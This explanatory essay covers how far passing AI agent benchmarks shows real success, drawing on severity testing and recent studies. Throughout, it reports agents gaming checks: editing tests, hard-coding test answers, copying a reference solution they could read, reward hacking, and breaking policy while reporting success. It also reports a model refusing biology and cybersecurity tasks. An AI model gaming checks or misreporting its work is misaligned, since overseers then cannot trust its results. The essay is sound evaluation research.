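In its main study, published in March 2026, METR examined whether passing patches were good enough to use. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, including the 31 that had failed. They were not told which patches came from AI. They accepted each patch or asked for changes, as they would with a real pull request.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model whose patches did as well as the human ones would score 100%. The models' scores were about 35 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the benchmark's tests before this adjustment, and still about 24 points lower after it.

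METR replaced the tests with human reviewers, but it also replaced the claim "the bug is gone" with "a maintainer would accept the patch", so its result isn't another estimate of how many "fixed" bugs remain. Maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the bug or broke something else, and those passes were false under either claim. They rejected many others because the code was verbose or ignored the project's standards. If such a patch fixes the bug, its pass is false only for the claim about maintainers.

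METR's figures allow a rough estimate of severity for this broader claim. The five models made 475 attempts at 95 problems, and 265 of them passed the tests. The unadjusted gap of 35 points implies that maintainers would have rejected about 166 of the passing patches. If they would also have rejected the 210 patches that failed, as METR assumes, a pass has a severity of about 0.56 for the claim that a maintainer would accept the work. With the adjusted gap, the severity is about 0.65.

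These averages look good because most patches that fail the tests are also bad for other reasons. But the severity is close to zero for patches that work but are badly written.

The maintainers were also imperfect judges. They couldn't run the projects' usual automated tests, some may have recognised the old human patches, and they disagreed with their own projects' past decisions about a third of the time. METR got similar results with a more lenient standard, which counted a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to acceptable.

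METR's study shows that a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified does not mean that maintainers would accept 60% of an agent's patches. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. They had one attempt each, whereas a human developer would usually get comments and revise the patch. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

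### An agent that does nothing

A check that compares database states can also pass an agent that does nothing, as *Establishing Best Practices* points out about Tau-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark that Advani studied. Tau-bench includes some requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed under the airline's rules. For these requests, the correct result is an unchanged database.

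These tasks make up 38% of the airline section and 6% of the retail section. An agent that returns only empty responses therefore scores 38% on airline tasks, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. An agent built on GPT-4o that attempted the tasks scored 35%.

For these tasks, the comparison is a good test of whether the agent left the ticket unchanged, but not of whether it recognised that the rules forbid the change, because an agent that understood the rules and an agent that crashed leave the same database behind. Also checking for a message that explains the refusal would distinguish the two. The benchmark's designers could have found the problem by running an agent that does nothing, which is about the easiest planted wrong solution to try.

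*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* gives other examples of checks that test the wrong thing. CVE-Bench measures whether agents can attack websites. In one kind of attack, the agent has to use the command SLEEP to make a database pause. The original check searched the database's log for that word, so an agent could pass by writing SLEEP somewhere in a query, even if the database never paused. This overstated agents' success by 32.5%. In KernelBench, agents write fast programs for graphics chips. The check runs these programs on random numbers but always arranges the numbers in the same way, and many programs that pass would fail with other arrangements. This overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

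Such faults can last because there is no second judgment to compare with the check's verdict. Caban (2026) notes in *Measurement Without Validity* that three of the four benchmarks examined use a single fixed scoring rule. The rule looks reliable because it gives the same work the same verdict every time, but consistency can't show that the verdict is correct.

### Robots that never touch the bell

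Robot benchmarks have a similar problem. Researchers often test the AI models that control robots in simulation, where a short program checks the objects' positions to determine whether the robot did its task. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined these programs in three benchmarks.

RoboTwin 2.0, one of the benchmarks, already runs a scripted expert on each test scene and keeps the scene only if the expert passes. This guards against false fails for robots that work exactly as the expert does. It can't reveal a false pass, because the expert always does the task properly.

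Song and colleagues looked for both kinds of error with a method they call SimAudit. An AI agent lists what the instruction requires and, separately, what the checking program accepts. Wherever the two lists differ, the agent proposes a situation that the check might misjudge and sets it up in the simulator. A different AI model then judges from pictures of the scene, without seeing the code, whether the robot completed the task.

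The agent proposed 568 situations across 142 tasks. The check gave the predicted verdict in 183, but the reviewing model rejected about two thirds of those, for example because real movement could not have produced the situation. After removing duplicates, Song and colleagues had 61 faults in the checks left, of which 40 caused false passes and 21 caused false fails. Two people reviewed all 61 and agreed with every one.

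In one of the false passes, the robot had to shake a bottle but passed after lifting it 3 centimetres. In another, it had to place a computer mouse on a stand. The check tested whether the robot had received the command to open its gripper, not whether it had released the mouse, so it passed a robot that was still holding the mouse 21 centimetres above the stand.

Song and colleagues then repaired the checks and scored the same attempts by existing control models with both versions. On RoboTwin 2.0, the model LingBot-VA originally passed 93.1% of its attempts, and the repaired checks reversed 3.3% of those passes. The model π0.5 originally passed 46.2%, and the repaired checks reversed 10.2% of those passes. If the repaired checks are right, a pass had a severity of about 0.69 for LingBot-VA and 0.92 for π0.5. As on SWE-bench Verified, the better performer had fewer wrong passes, but the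 original check caught a smaller share of its failures.

Errors on individual tasks can be larger than the averages suggest. In a bell-pressing task, π0.5 lost all its passes when rechecked, because its gripper always stopped above the bell without touching it. Another model, X-VLA, fell from 95% to 20% on the same task, while LingBot-VA kept every pass. The original check was therefore a poor test for π0.5 and X-VLA.

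RoboDojo, another of the benchmarks, had the opposite fault of failing correct work. The repaired checks reversed many of its fails but none of its passes, so it would look excellent if judged by severity alone. One control model's success rate rose from 30.0% to 39.1%, which means the original check had passed only about 77% of that model's correct work.

The repairs did not change the ranking of the models on any of the three benchmarks, so the original checks were enough to identify the best model. But those checks would have misled anyone who wanted to know whether a particular robot had pressed the bell.

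### The right result by breaking the rules

An agent can reach the correct final state and still do unacceptable work. Suppose the shop's agent refunds exactly $40 for order 5117 but never confirms that the person asking is the customer. A comparison of database states will pass the refund. That pass is correct if the claim is only that the shop sent the money, but false if the claim is that the agent followed the shop's rules in handling the refund.

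Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call such a case a "corrupt success". They ran three models on tau-bench's airline and retail tasks and used GPT-5 as a judge to look through the transcripts of the runs that passed. The judge asked six questions about each run:

- Did the agent's actions follow the company's policy?
- Did it describe the policy correctly?
- Did it really do what it said it had done?
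- Did it report prices, dates and other data accurately?
- Did it respect the customer's wishes?
- Did it answer the customer's questions?

A run that failed any of these six conditions no longer counted as a success. In the retail task results below, severity applies to the combined claim that the agent reached the right result and met all six conditions.

| Model | Passed the benchmark's check | Also met all six conditions | Share of passes that broke a condition | Severity of a pass |
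|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% | 0.50 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 56% | 0.53 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 76% | 0.38 |

Across both kinds of task, 27% to 78% of the passes broke at least one condition, depending on the model. Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking on the original retail check but did worse once the extra conditions applied. A company choosing between them would therefore pick a different model depending on whether it counts those conditions as part of the task.

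The benchmark's check can't catch a run that breaks a rule but still ends in the right state. As with badly written code, the test's severity against this failure is zero, which these averages don't show.

An AI judge produced these results, and in GPT-5's case the judge was grading its own model's work. Cao and colleagues checked all 131 airline runs the judge had marked as corrupt successes and confirmed about 94% to 95%. That is good evidence that the judge rarely reported a violation that hadn't happened. It doesn't show how many violations the judge missed, because they did not do the same check on the runs it had cleared.

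The larger difficulty is deciding which violations matter. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring treats all violations as equally serious. An agent that sends the right refund but misstates how long refunds usually take would fail, just like one that refunds a customer who isn't entitled to the money. Many of the violations were milder ones. For example, wrong statements about policy made up 48% of Kimi-K2-Thinking's violations on airline tasks, while actions against policy made up 30%. A company might want to count only the actions, which would lower its estimate of how many passes were false.

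No run can be both a corrupt success and one of the false claims of success that Advani counted, because Advani's false claims came from runs that failed the benchmark's check, while Cao and colleagues looked at runs that passed. The estimate that about 93% of agents' success reports were true relied on the benchmark's check to decide which runs had succeeded. If the customer also expects the agent to have followed the rules, the share of true reports could be much lower.

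Cao and colleagues also found a few runs that passed by accident. In these runs, the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never had a chance to carry out the action.

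## When the agent has seen, tried or shaped the check

Two coding agents try to fix the shop's coupon bug, and both fixes pass the same 200 tests. One agent never saw the tests and submitted a single fix. The other could read the tests and submitted 20 versions before one passed. The second agent's pass is weaker evidence that the bug is gone, even though the test logs may be identical.

Error statistics can account for this because it treats the procedure that produced a result as part of the evidence. Mayo (2014), in *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts*, extends the severity requirement to cases where someone has used the data to build or choose the hypothesis. In those cases, the whole procedure that led to the match between data and hypothesis must have been very unlikely to produce such a good match if the hypothesis were false. For an agent, the procedure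 includes what it could read, how many times it could try, and which of its results it reported.

### How searching changes an error rate

Hunting for significance is the best-known example. Suppose a researcher compares two groups in 20 ways and reports only the largest difference, which is significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce a difference that large in 5% of single comparisons, but in 20 independent comparisons it would produce at least one about 64% of the time, as the sociologist Hanan Selvin pointed out in 1957. Mayo's *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts* (2008) distinguishes the computed error rate, here 5%, from the actual one, here 64%.

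Stopping when the result is favourable has a similar effect. A researcher might recalculate a 95% confidence interval after every new measurement and stop as soon as it excludes zero. If the measurements are normally distributed, the interval is certain to exclude zero eventually, even if the true value is zero.

A researcher can also test a hypothesis on the data that suggested it. In her book chapter *Tour III Auditing* (2018), Mayo invents a Dr Hack, whose company's drug fails on all ten outcomes its trials were designed to measure. He tells his analyst to keep searching the data until some group of patients appears to benefit, then reports that benefit to doctors and shareholders. The group might really benefit, but he would need new data to show it.

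Some statisticians deny that any of this changes the evidence. Mayo quotes the epidemiologist Steven Goodman, who writes that it "defies scientific sense" to adjust a measure of evidence for considerations unrelated to the data. *p-Hacking in the Formal Inference Approach* (2026) defends an approach in which only the computed error rate is relevant and comparing it with an "actual" rate is inappropriate. This view has some appeal for judging agents' work, since a fix is right or wrong regardless of how many others the agent discarded.

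### Twenty attempts at one check

Suppose a check passes 5% of wrong attempts, and an agent may retry until it gets a pass. If its attempts are all wrong and independent of each other, the probability of a pass within 20 attempts is:

> 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

| Attempts allowed | Probability that a wrong attempt passes | Severity of the final pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.95 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.77 |
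| 10 | 40% | 0.60 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.36 |

In the top row, the agent gets one attempt at a hidden check. The other rows use the same check and differ only in the number of attempts.

Suppose a shop has 100 tasks. The agent always gets 50 right and the other 50 wrong, and the check passes all correct work and 5% of wrong attempts. With one attempt per task, the shop can expect 50 correct passes and 2.5 false ones, so about 95% of its passes are correct. With up to 20 attempts per task, it can expect about 32 false passes, and only 61% of its passes are correct. Every pass after the first attempt is false, so if the shop knew which attempt produced each pass, it could discard the later ones and get back to about 95%.

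Goodman's side does better if we instead assume that every attempt at every task has an independent 50% chance of being right. A pass on the twentieth attempt would then be as likely to be correct as a pass on the first, again about 95%. Real agents probably fall somewhere between the two assumptions. A long run of failures usually suggests that the agent can't do the task, so the shop should want to know about the failures.

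The 64% also depends on the wrong attempts being independent. If the agent submits the same wrong work 20 times, a script will normally return the same result each time, so the risk stays at 5%. Detailed feedback raises the risk above 64%, because each version can come closer to what the script accepts.

The shop could compensate with a check that passes only 0.25% of wrong attempts, which keeps the total risk over 20 attempts just below 5% (a Bonferroni correction). But to confirm such a low rate, the shop would have to plant about 1,200 faults and see the check reject every one. Running a second, hidden check once, on the final version, would usually take less work.

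### When fitting the data does no harm

Mayo once thought that hypotheses should always come before the data, but a dent in her 1976 Camaro helped change her mind. She searched near the scene for a car whose tail fin matched the dent, and the police had its driver reverse into the Camaro. The fin fitted perfectly and had silver paint chips on it. Mayo had used the dent both to find the suspect and as evidence against him, but the wrong car would have been unlikely to fit so well.

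The philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober objected that Mayo's account can't allow such cases. In their example, Marsha measures her desk and reports a length of 150 centimetres, give or take one. Whatever the tape shows, she will report a length that fits it, so her claim seems to have had no chance of failing. Mayo replied that they had confused two probabilities. Marsha is certain to report some length that fits her reading, but she is very unlikely to report a false one. If the desk were 200 centimetres long, she would have reported about 200.

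Mayo contrasts this with Immanuel Velikovsky, who believed that ancient peoples had lived through great cataclysms. When a culture kept records but none of them described these events, he concluded that it had collective amnesia. He could have said this about any culture whose records lacked the events, whether or not it had forgotten anything.

An agent that keeps working until it passes a check may or may not be able to pass without doing the task. If the check is whether $40 from the shop appears on the customer's card statement, the agent will find it hard to pass without sending a refund. But if the check is whether a function calculates a $45 refund for one discounted lamp, the agent could pass by making the function return $45 for every item.

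Searching can even strengthen evidence. In *Frequentist statistics as a theory of inductive inference*, Mayo and David Cox consider a search through a DNA database for the source of a crime-scene sample. False matches are very rare and only one person can be the source, so each person the search rules out slightly strengthens the case against the one who matches. Similar reasoning applies when a coding agent looks for the one earlier change that broke the refund function, but not when it tries 20 possible fixes, because all 20 may be wrong.

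Mayo was surprised by how often there is no general way to calculate how a search affects error rates. The same is usually true for agents, because nobody knows how much their attempts depend on each other. The best evidence comes from cases where researchers can see how an agent passed, or can compare its results on visible and hidden checks.

### Answers from training

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, partly because some tests were flawed and partly because models had been trained on some of the problems and solutions. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a new option with a particular name, which the problem description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the approximate version of Django that had introduced the option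 and a prediction that hidden tests would check for the new behaviour.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about each problem over 15 turns. All three reproduced the human fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. For one problem, Gemini needed only the ID. GPT-5 could see the human fixes and might have revealed them, so OpenAI had another AI judge check the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI does not say how many of the 500 problems the models knew, so nobody can use the finding to correct the models' scores.

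A fix that a model remembers will usually work, so a pass is good evidence that the bug is gone. But it is a poor test of whether the agent can fix bugs it has not seen, because an agent that could only recall fixes would pass too. This matters most to someone using a benchmark to choose an agent, because the bugs they need fixed, such as the shop's own refund bug, are unlikely to be in any model's training data.

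### Answers the agent could look up

An agent may also find the answer while working on a task. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, described several such cases in late 2025. It treats them separately from training contamination because they can occur even when a problem is newer than the model.

CAISI used an AI tool to search its old transcripts for cases where a model solved a task in an unintended way, and people confirmed each success. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, GPT-5 solved a puzzle with an answer from the internet three times and o3 did so once. On 498 problems from SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice found a later version of the code in which someone had already fixed the bug. Two cases in 498 would hardly change a score, though CAISI warns that its tool may have missed others. Models attempted unintended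 solutions much more often than they succeeded.

Agents can look up answers to SWE-Bench Pro tasks, even though OpenAI found less training contamination in that benchmark than in SWE-bench Verified. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports that agents could find existing fixes in a project's history or online. CAIS blocked the routes it knew about in its own copy of the benchmark and cautioned that more powerful models might find others. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a run on SWE-Bench Pro in which the agent could read both the reference solution and the hidden tests. The agent confirmed that its files were byte-for-byte identical to the solution and submitted them.

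That pass has no severity as a test of whether the agent can work out a fix, since any agent that can copy a file would have passed. It is still good evidence that the fix works. A maintainer may be glad if an agent finds an existing fix, but CAISI objects because the benchmark is supposed to represent a problem that nobody has solved yet.

### Work tuned to the visible examples

Customers often explain what they want by giving examples, and an agent may then produce work that handles little beyond those examples. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking coding agents to build or improve other agents. In one group of ten tasks, the coding agent started from scratch with written requirements and two example cases, and could see its scores on the examples as it worked. An AI judge then scored the finished product on six hidden cases.

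Five models attempted each of these tasks once. In eleven of the 50 runs, the product scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible examples by the end of development. These eleven products averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One had the answers to its two examples written into the code.

The published scores allow a rough estimate of severity. Suppose that 90 on the visible examples is a pass and that a product scoring below 50 on the hidden cases is bad. Then 47 of the 50 products were bad, and at least ten of the eleven that passed were bad. The severity of a pass is between 0.77 and 0.79, but most passes were still false because so few of the products were good.

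Tuning does not explain the whole gap. Wang and colleagues deliberately gave the hidden cases requirements that the examples did not cover, so an agent that had built only part of the product, without tuning it to the visible cases, would also do worse on the hidden ones. In another group of tasks, the coding agents had to improve an existing agent's score on a benchmark. The comparison is cleaner there because the visible and hidden cases came from the same pool. The agents gained 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the hidden ones. Part of that gap probably comes from selection, because the procedure kept the version that scored best on the visible cases, and some of its lead would have been luck.

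Examples help an agent build the product, so taking them away would not help the customer. In a small follow-up with two tasks and three runs per condition, giving the agent two examples instead of none raised the average hidden score by about 30 points on each task. Giving it four brought no further improvement. Once the agent has used the examples to build the product, though, they are poor evidence that the product is finished.

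In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in 30 larger programming tasks, from a small file reader to an operating system. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden tests use the same features together. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests. But the pass rate of Claude Code, one of the coding agents, was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests, depending on how it searched for solutions. More rounds of work did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

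An agent that sincerely tried to build a database but could not make its parts work together would show the same gap as one that pursued the score at the expense of the real goal. Zhao and colleagues call the gap "reward hacking", which assumes the agent was pursuing the score, but weaker models had larger gaps, which is consistent with inability. The visible tests have low severity in either case.

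### A pass without the task

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, identified false passes without needing a better check by altering the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. For example, they changed an expected answer from 2 to 3. They told the agents to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone and, in the main experiments, stop and report any wrong test. An agent could therefore pass only by violating the instructions.

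GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks when one expected result was wrong, and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On shorter problems from LiveCodeBench with one wrong expected result, it passed 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that handled the test cases differently from other inputs.

Every pass on these tasks is false, so the severity is one minus the pass rate, which is 0.24 for GPT-5 in the worst of these cases. Its 76% false-pass rate doesn't carry over to ordinary tasks, where an agent can also pass by doing the work. CAISI looked for fixes on the ordinary SWE-bench Verified that passed the tests but clearly did not solve the problem, and found five by o4-mini in 498 problems and none by GPT-5. Its tool may have missed some, and the benchmark restores any tests that an agent has edited. The altered tasks are a better guide to what happens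 when an agent can't satisfy a check honestly, for instance because one of the shop's old tests still expects the wrong refund.

The rates also depend heavily on conditions that an evaluator can control:

- Hiding the tests reduced the rate of such passes to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original problems.
- Allowing several submissions with feedback, averaged over all models, raised the pass rate on the original problems from 80% to 83% and on the tasks with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%.
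- Giving GPT-5 a way to stop and ask for human help cut its rate on those contradictory tasks from 54% to 9%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

The figures for repeated submissions show a milder form of the effect in the retry example. The extra attempts produced a few more real solutions and slightly more false passes. A shop that sees only the passes can't tell which of them are real solutions.

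### One analysis out of many

Agents that analyse scientific data can search for significant results much faster than Dr Hack's analyst. Analyses of the same data usually overlap, so the risk that at least one of 20 gives a significant result by chance is often lower than Selvin's 64%, but it is harder to calculate. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that agents can now compute significance automatically, but that there is no comparable way to decide whether a test was suitable or needs correcting for the number of tests.

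In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same US health survey and opposite goals. Agent A had to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and Agent B had to find no such relationship. Both had to make choices that a researcher could defend, and both reached their goals. A found that an extra 10 units of vitamin D went with a depression score 0.045 points lower on a scale from 0 to 27, a highly significant result (p = 0.0006). B found practically no relationship (p = 0.855).

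The two results conflict less than they seem to. On A's scale, B's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher, so it includes A's estimate. B's analysis was too imprecise to be a severe test of whether such a small relationship exists, so it did not refute the one A found.

The experiment also restricted the agents' choice of analysis. A was instructed to adjust for income, education and other factors, and B to adjust for little more than age and sex. Each agent could try one more analysis if the first result was unsatisfactory. Fa and Culjak call it a toy setup, but it does show that a reader who receives only one of the reports can't tell that someone had asked for its conclusion.

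One proposal is that agents publish their best attempts to refute a claim alongside the claim, since agents have made such attempts almost effortless. This is close to Popper's advice, but it still allows the same kind of selection. An agent could run 20 attempts at refutation and publish only the three that its claim survived.

A complete count of the tests makes it harder to present chance results as findings. *Tour III Auditing* describes a study of infant care from the 1940s in which William Sewell ran 460 significance tests and found 18 significant results. Chance alone would have produced about 23. Someone looking for a publishable result could have reported only the 18, but Sewell reported all the tests and concluded that they cast serious doubt on the Freudian advice of the time. An agent's transcript can supply a similar count if it includes every session in which someone tested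 the question on the data.

### Planted faults and agents that aim for a pass

Planting wrong solutions is a good way to measure a check, but it can overstate the check's severity against an agent that has adapted to it. Suppose a script misses one kind of fault, which makes up 2% of the faults that people plant, so its measured severity is about 0.98. An agent that keeps revising its work until the script passes will, unless it gives up, end with either correct work or a fault that the script misses. The planted faults show how often the script misses a typical mistake, but the agent's retries have removed the mistakes that the script catches.

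In an extreme case from SpecBench, an agent was asked to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. It wrote 2,900 lines that stored responses to the test inputs. Someone planting faults in a real compiler would probably break one feature at a time. Tests of each feature would catch many of those faults, but they could not catch a program built around the tests.

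Even a hidden check that the agent faces only once may not avoid the problem entirely. CAISI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have described coding agents that found ways during training to pass tests without making the requested fix. Such an agent could guess what a hidden test typically checks, although the near-zero rate with hidden tests in Zhong and colleagues' experiment suggests that guessing a test's contents is much harder than reading them.

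A more realistic measurement would give a second agent the same access and number of attempts, and ask it to produce wrong work that passes. Its success rate would better estimate the risk from an agent that aims to pass the check, but would overstate how often the check misses ordinary slips. An evaluator with enough resources should measure both rates. The hidden cases also have to stay out of development. If the shop keeps using the hidden score to revise its agent or choose among several, the agent gradually becomes fitted to the hidden cases, just as it would to visible ones.

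## What a benchmark score shows and how it is reported

A company choosing an agent usually looks at its pass rate, the share of a benchmark's tasks on which the check passed, and compares it with other agents' rates, rather than looking at single passes. Anything that makes a single pass weaker evidence can also make a pass rate weaker evidence. The strength of a pass rate as evidence also depends on factors such as whether the benchmark has enough tasks and whether they resemble the company's own work.

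### What reports of success leave out

Confirmation-based reporting presents passes as evidence of success without saying how likely the check was to catch a failure. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) is an example. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and combines their results on several benchmarks into one index, ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Astra scored five points more than its predecessor and overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (60 points) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (59). The piece also compares what the models cost per task.

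A buyer can use all of this, but the ranking leaves out the share of wrong work that the checks pass, the number of attempts each model had, and the kinds of failure the tasks could expose. Some of those details may belong on a methods page rather than in a news item, but a reader with only the ranking can't tell whether the one-point gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 reflects the models' work or the mistakes that the checks missed.

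Companies announcing a new model often list individual achievements. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with several, including three working electronic devices, solutions to two open problems in black hole physics, and a formal version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The list omits the number of attempts. This hardly matters for the claim that the models can do these things, because, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out, a success conclusively establishes that a system can do at least that much. Proof-checking software would almost certainly have rejected a proof with a gap in it, however many failed drafts came first. But the number of attempts does matter for predicting what the next customer will get, since three working devices from three attempts is a much better record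 than three from 300.

A few extra figures can make a report much more informative. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), from another company that tests models, gives margins of error with its scores. Vals AI also found that the model often refused tasks related to biology or cybersecurity, so it ran the model with two other Claude models as backups. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of work in a computer terminal, the model scored 85.02% with the backups and 79.03% if every task they helped on counts as a failure. They helped on 23 of 267 tasks, and the two scores imply that 16 of those passed. The two scores support different claims about the tasks, and a company that would also use the backups should prefer the higher one.

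### How severely a score tests a claim

Suppose the shop's refund agent passes 80 of 100 benchmark tasks. Its true pass rate is the share it would pass of all the tasks those 100 represent. No score can strictly refute a claim about this rate, because an agent with a true rate of 60% could pass 80 tasks by luck. *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances* (2023) makes the general point that a limited set of data can't meet Popper's strict standard for falsification.

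Mayo's calculation measures how improbable such luck would be. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) explains that a severe tester continues after the test itself, to find out which values the data support. An evaluator can therefore try several thresholds, *p*, for the same score:

> severity of "the true pass rate exceeds p" = probability of 80 or fewer passes in 100, if the true pass rate is exactly p
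>
> = sum over k from 0 to 80 of C(100, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(100 − k)

Here C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 100 tasks pass. If the true rate were below *p*, a score of 80 or less would be more likely, so the formula gives the worst case.

| Claim | Severity |
|---|---|
| The true pass rate exceeds 70% | 0.99 |
| The true pass rate exceeds 75% | 0.90 |
| The true pass rate exceeds 80% | 0.54 |

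The score severely tests the first claim but barely tests the third, because an agent with a true rate of exactly 80% would score 80 or less about half the time. Mayo's formula includes results equal to the observed one. A more cautious evaluator could count only scores below 80, as in the tea-tasting example. The severities for the three claims would then be 0.98, 0.85 and 0.44.

A larger benchmark allows a tighter claim. The claim that an agent's true pass rate exceeds 78% has a severity of about 0.72 if the agent passes 80 of 100 tasks, and about 0.94 if it passes 800 of 1,000.

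These figures assume that the tasks are independent draws from one population. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists this as one of three conditions for reading a score as an estimate of performance on new cases. The tasks must also be independent of the model, which rules out training on them, and there must be enough of them. Benchmark tasks are often not independent draws. All 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 projects, so an agent that misunderstands one project may fail many of its problems.

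In an extreme case, the 100 refund tasks might consist of 20 groups of five, with the agent always passing or failing a whole group. The evaluator would then have only 20 independent results, 16 of them passes. The severity for "exceeds 70%" would fall from 0.99 to 0.89, and for "exceeds 75%" from 0.90 to 0.77. The higher figures assume that all 100 results are independent. *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015) notes that error probabilities generally rest on model assumptions of this kind. Anyone who reports a severity should state these assumptions.

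### Correcting a score for a faulty check

The figures in the table account only for sampling error, the risk that these 100 tasks happened to suit the agent. They would be the same if the check ignored the agent's work and passed 80% of everything at random. They are severities for a claim about how often the check passes the agent's work, but the shop wants to know how often the agent does the work correctly.

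To get from one to the other, the evaluator needs two more numbers: *s*, the share of right work that the check passes, and *f*, the share of wrong work that it passes. If the agent does a share *t* of tasks correctly, the expected pass rate is the right work that passes plus the wrong work that passes:

> pass rate = s × t + f × (1 − t)

Solving for *t* gives the true success rate:

> t = (pass rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

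If the refund check passes all correct work and 20% of wrong work, a pass rate of 80% means a success rate of (0.8 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 75%. Out of 100 tasks, the agent did 75 correctly and all of those passed, along with 5 of the 25 it got wrong. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The seemingly small correction lowers the severities a lot. An agent with a true success rate of 75% would now score 80 on average, so the claim that the agent succeeds on more than 75% of tasks has a severity of 0.54 instead of 0.90. For "more than 70%" the severity falls from 0.99 to 0.85, and for "more than 80%" it falls from 0.54 to 0.17.

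False fails lower the score, so they can offset false passes. If the same check also rejected 5% of correct work, the formula would give (0.8 − 0.2) ÷ (0.95 − 0.2) = 80%, the same as the uncorrected score, because four false passes would cancel four false fails. Eight of the 100 verdicts would still be wrong, which matters to anyone who relies on the check for a single refund.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of *f* and *s*. If the evaluator knows only that *f* lies between 0.1 and 0.3, the success rate could be anywhere from 71% to 78%, before allowing for sampling error.

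An evaluator also cannot measure *f* once and apply it to every agent. Based on figures from Yu and colleagues, *f* on SWE-bench Verified was about 0.44 for the top agent and under 0.03 for Llama 4 Scout. Correcting Llama 4 Scout's 8% pass rate with the top agent's *f* would give a success rate below zero.

### Choosing the best of many systems

When a shop tries 20 agents and keeps the one with the highest score, that score is more likely to be high by luck, just as an agent that retries a task is more likely to pass by luck. Suppose the best agent scores 80. Someone who hears only about that agent would calculate a severity of 0.90 for the claim that its true rate exceeds 75%. But the shop would have accepted whichever agent scored highest. If all 20 had a true rate of exactly 75% and their scores were independent, the probability that none would score above 80 is only 0.9^20, or about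 0.12. Selection matters less when the agents find the same tasks hard, because their scores then rise and fall together, or when one agent is so much better than the rest that it would win without luck.

The remedy is to choose the agent on one set of tasks and measure it on another. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* with three ways of organising an agent's work. The first was a basic loop of reasoning and tool use, the second added planning and a verification step, and the third asked for approval before irreversible actions. They ran each one twice on 80 customer-service tasks from tau-bench, using half of the tasks to pick a winner and the other half to test it.

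With the small model Qwen3-8B, planning and verification beat the basic loop by 3.75 percentage points on the first 40 tasks and tied with it on the other 40. A lead of 3.75 points over 80 runs is three extra successes, so it isn't surprising that it vanished. With another small model, the approval step did best on the first 40 tasks and still led by 2.5 points on the other 40, but that lead was too small to confirm.

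Xu and colleagues note that these results don't show that the methods are equally good, because a test on 40 tasks has little chance of detecting a modest improvement. The models were also weak, and many tasks were too hard for every method. The experiment does show how easily a team could have adopted a verification step based on three runs.

### The same agent on another day

An agent that passes 80 of 100 tasks today may pass a different 80 tomorrow. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe that an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks can have the same accuracy as one that fails at random. They propose twelve measures of reliability, apply them to 15 models on two benchmarks, and find that recent gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability.

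One of their measures concerns consistent outcomes. The evaluator runs each task several times and finds the share of runs that passed, *p*:

> outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task that the agent always passes or always fails contributes 1, and a task that it passes half the time contributes 0. Two agents with the same pass rate can differ greatly on this measure.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
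|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Always passes the same 80 tasks and fails the other 20 | Has an 80% chance on every task |
| Pass rate | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Tasks passed in four runs out of four | 80 | About 41 |

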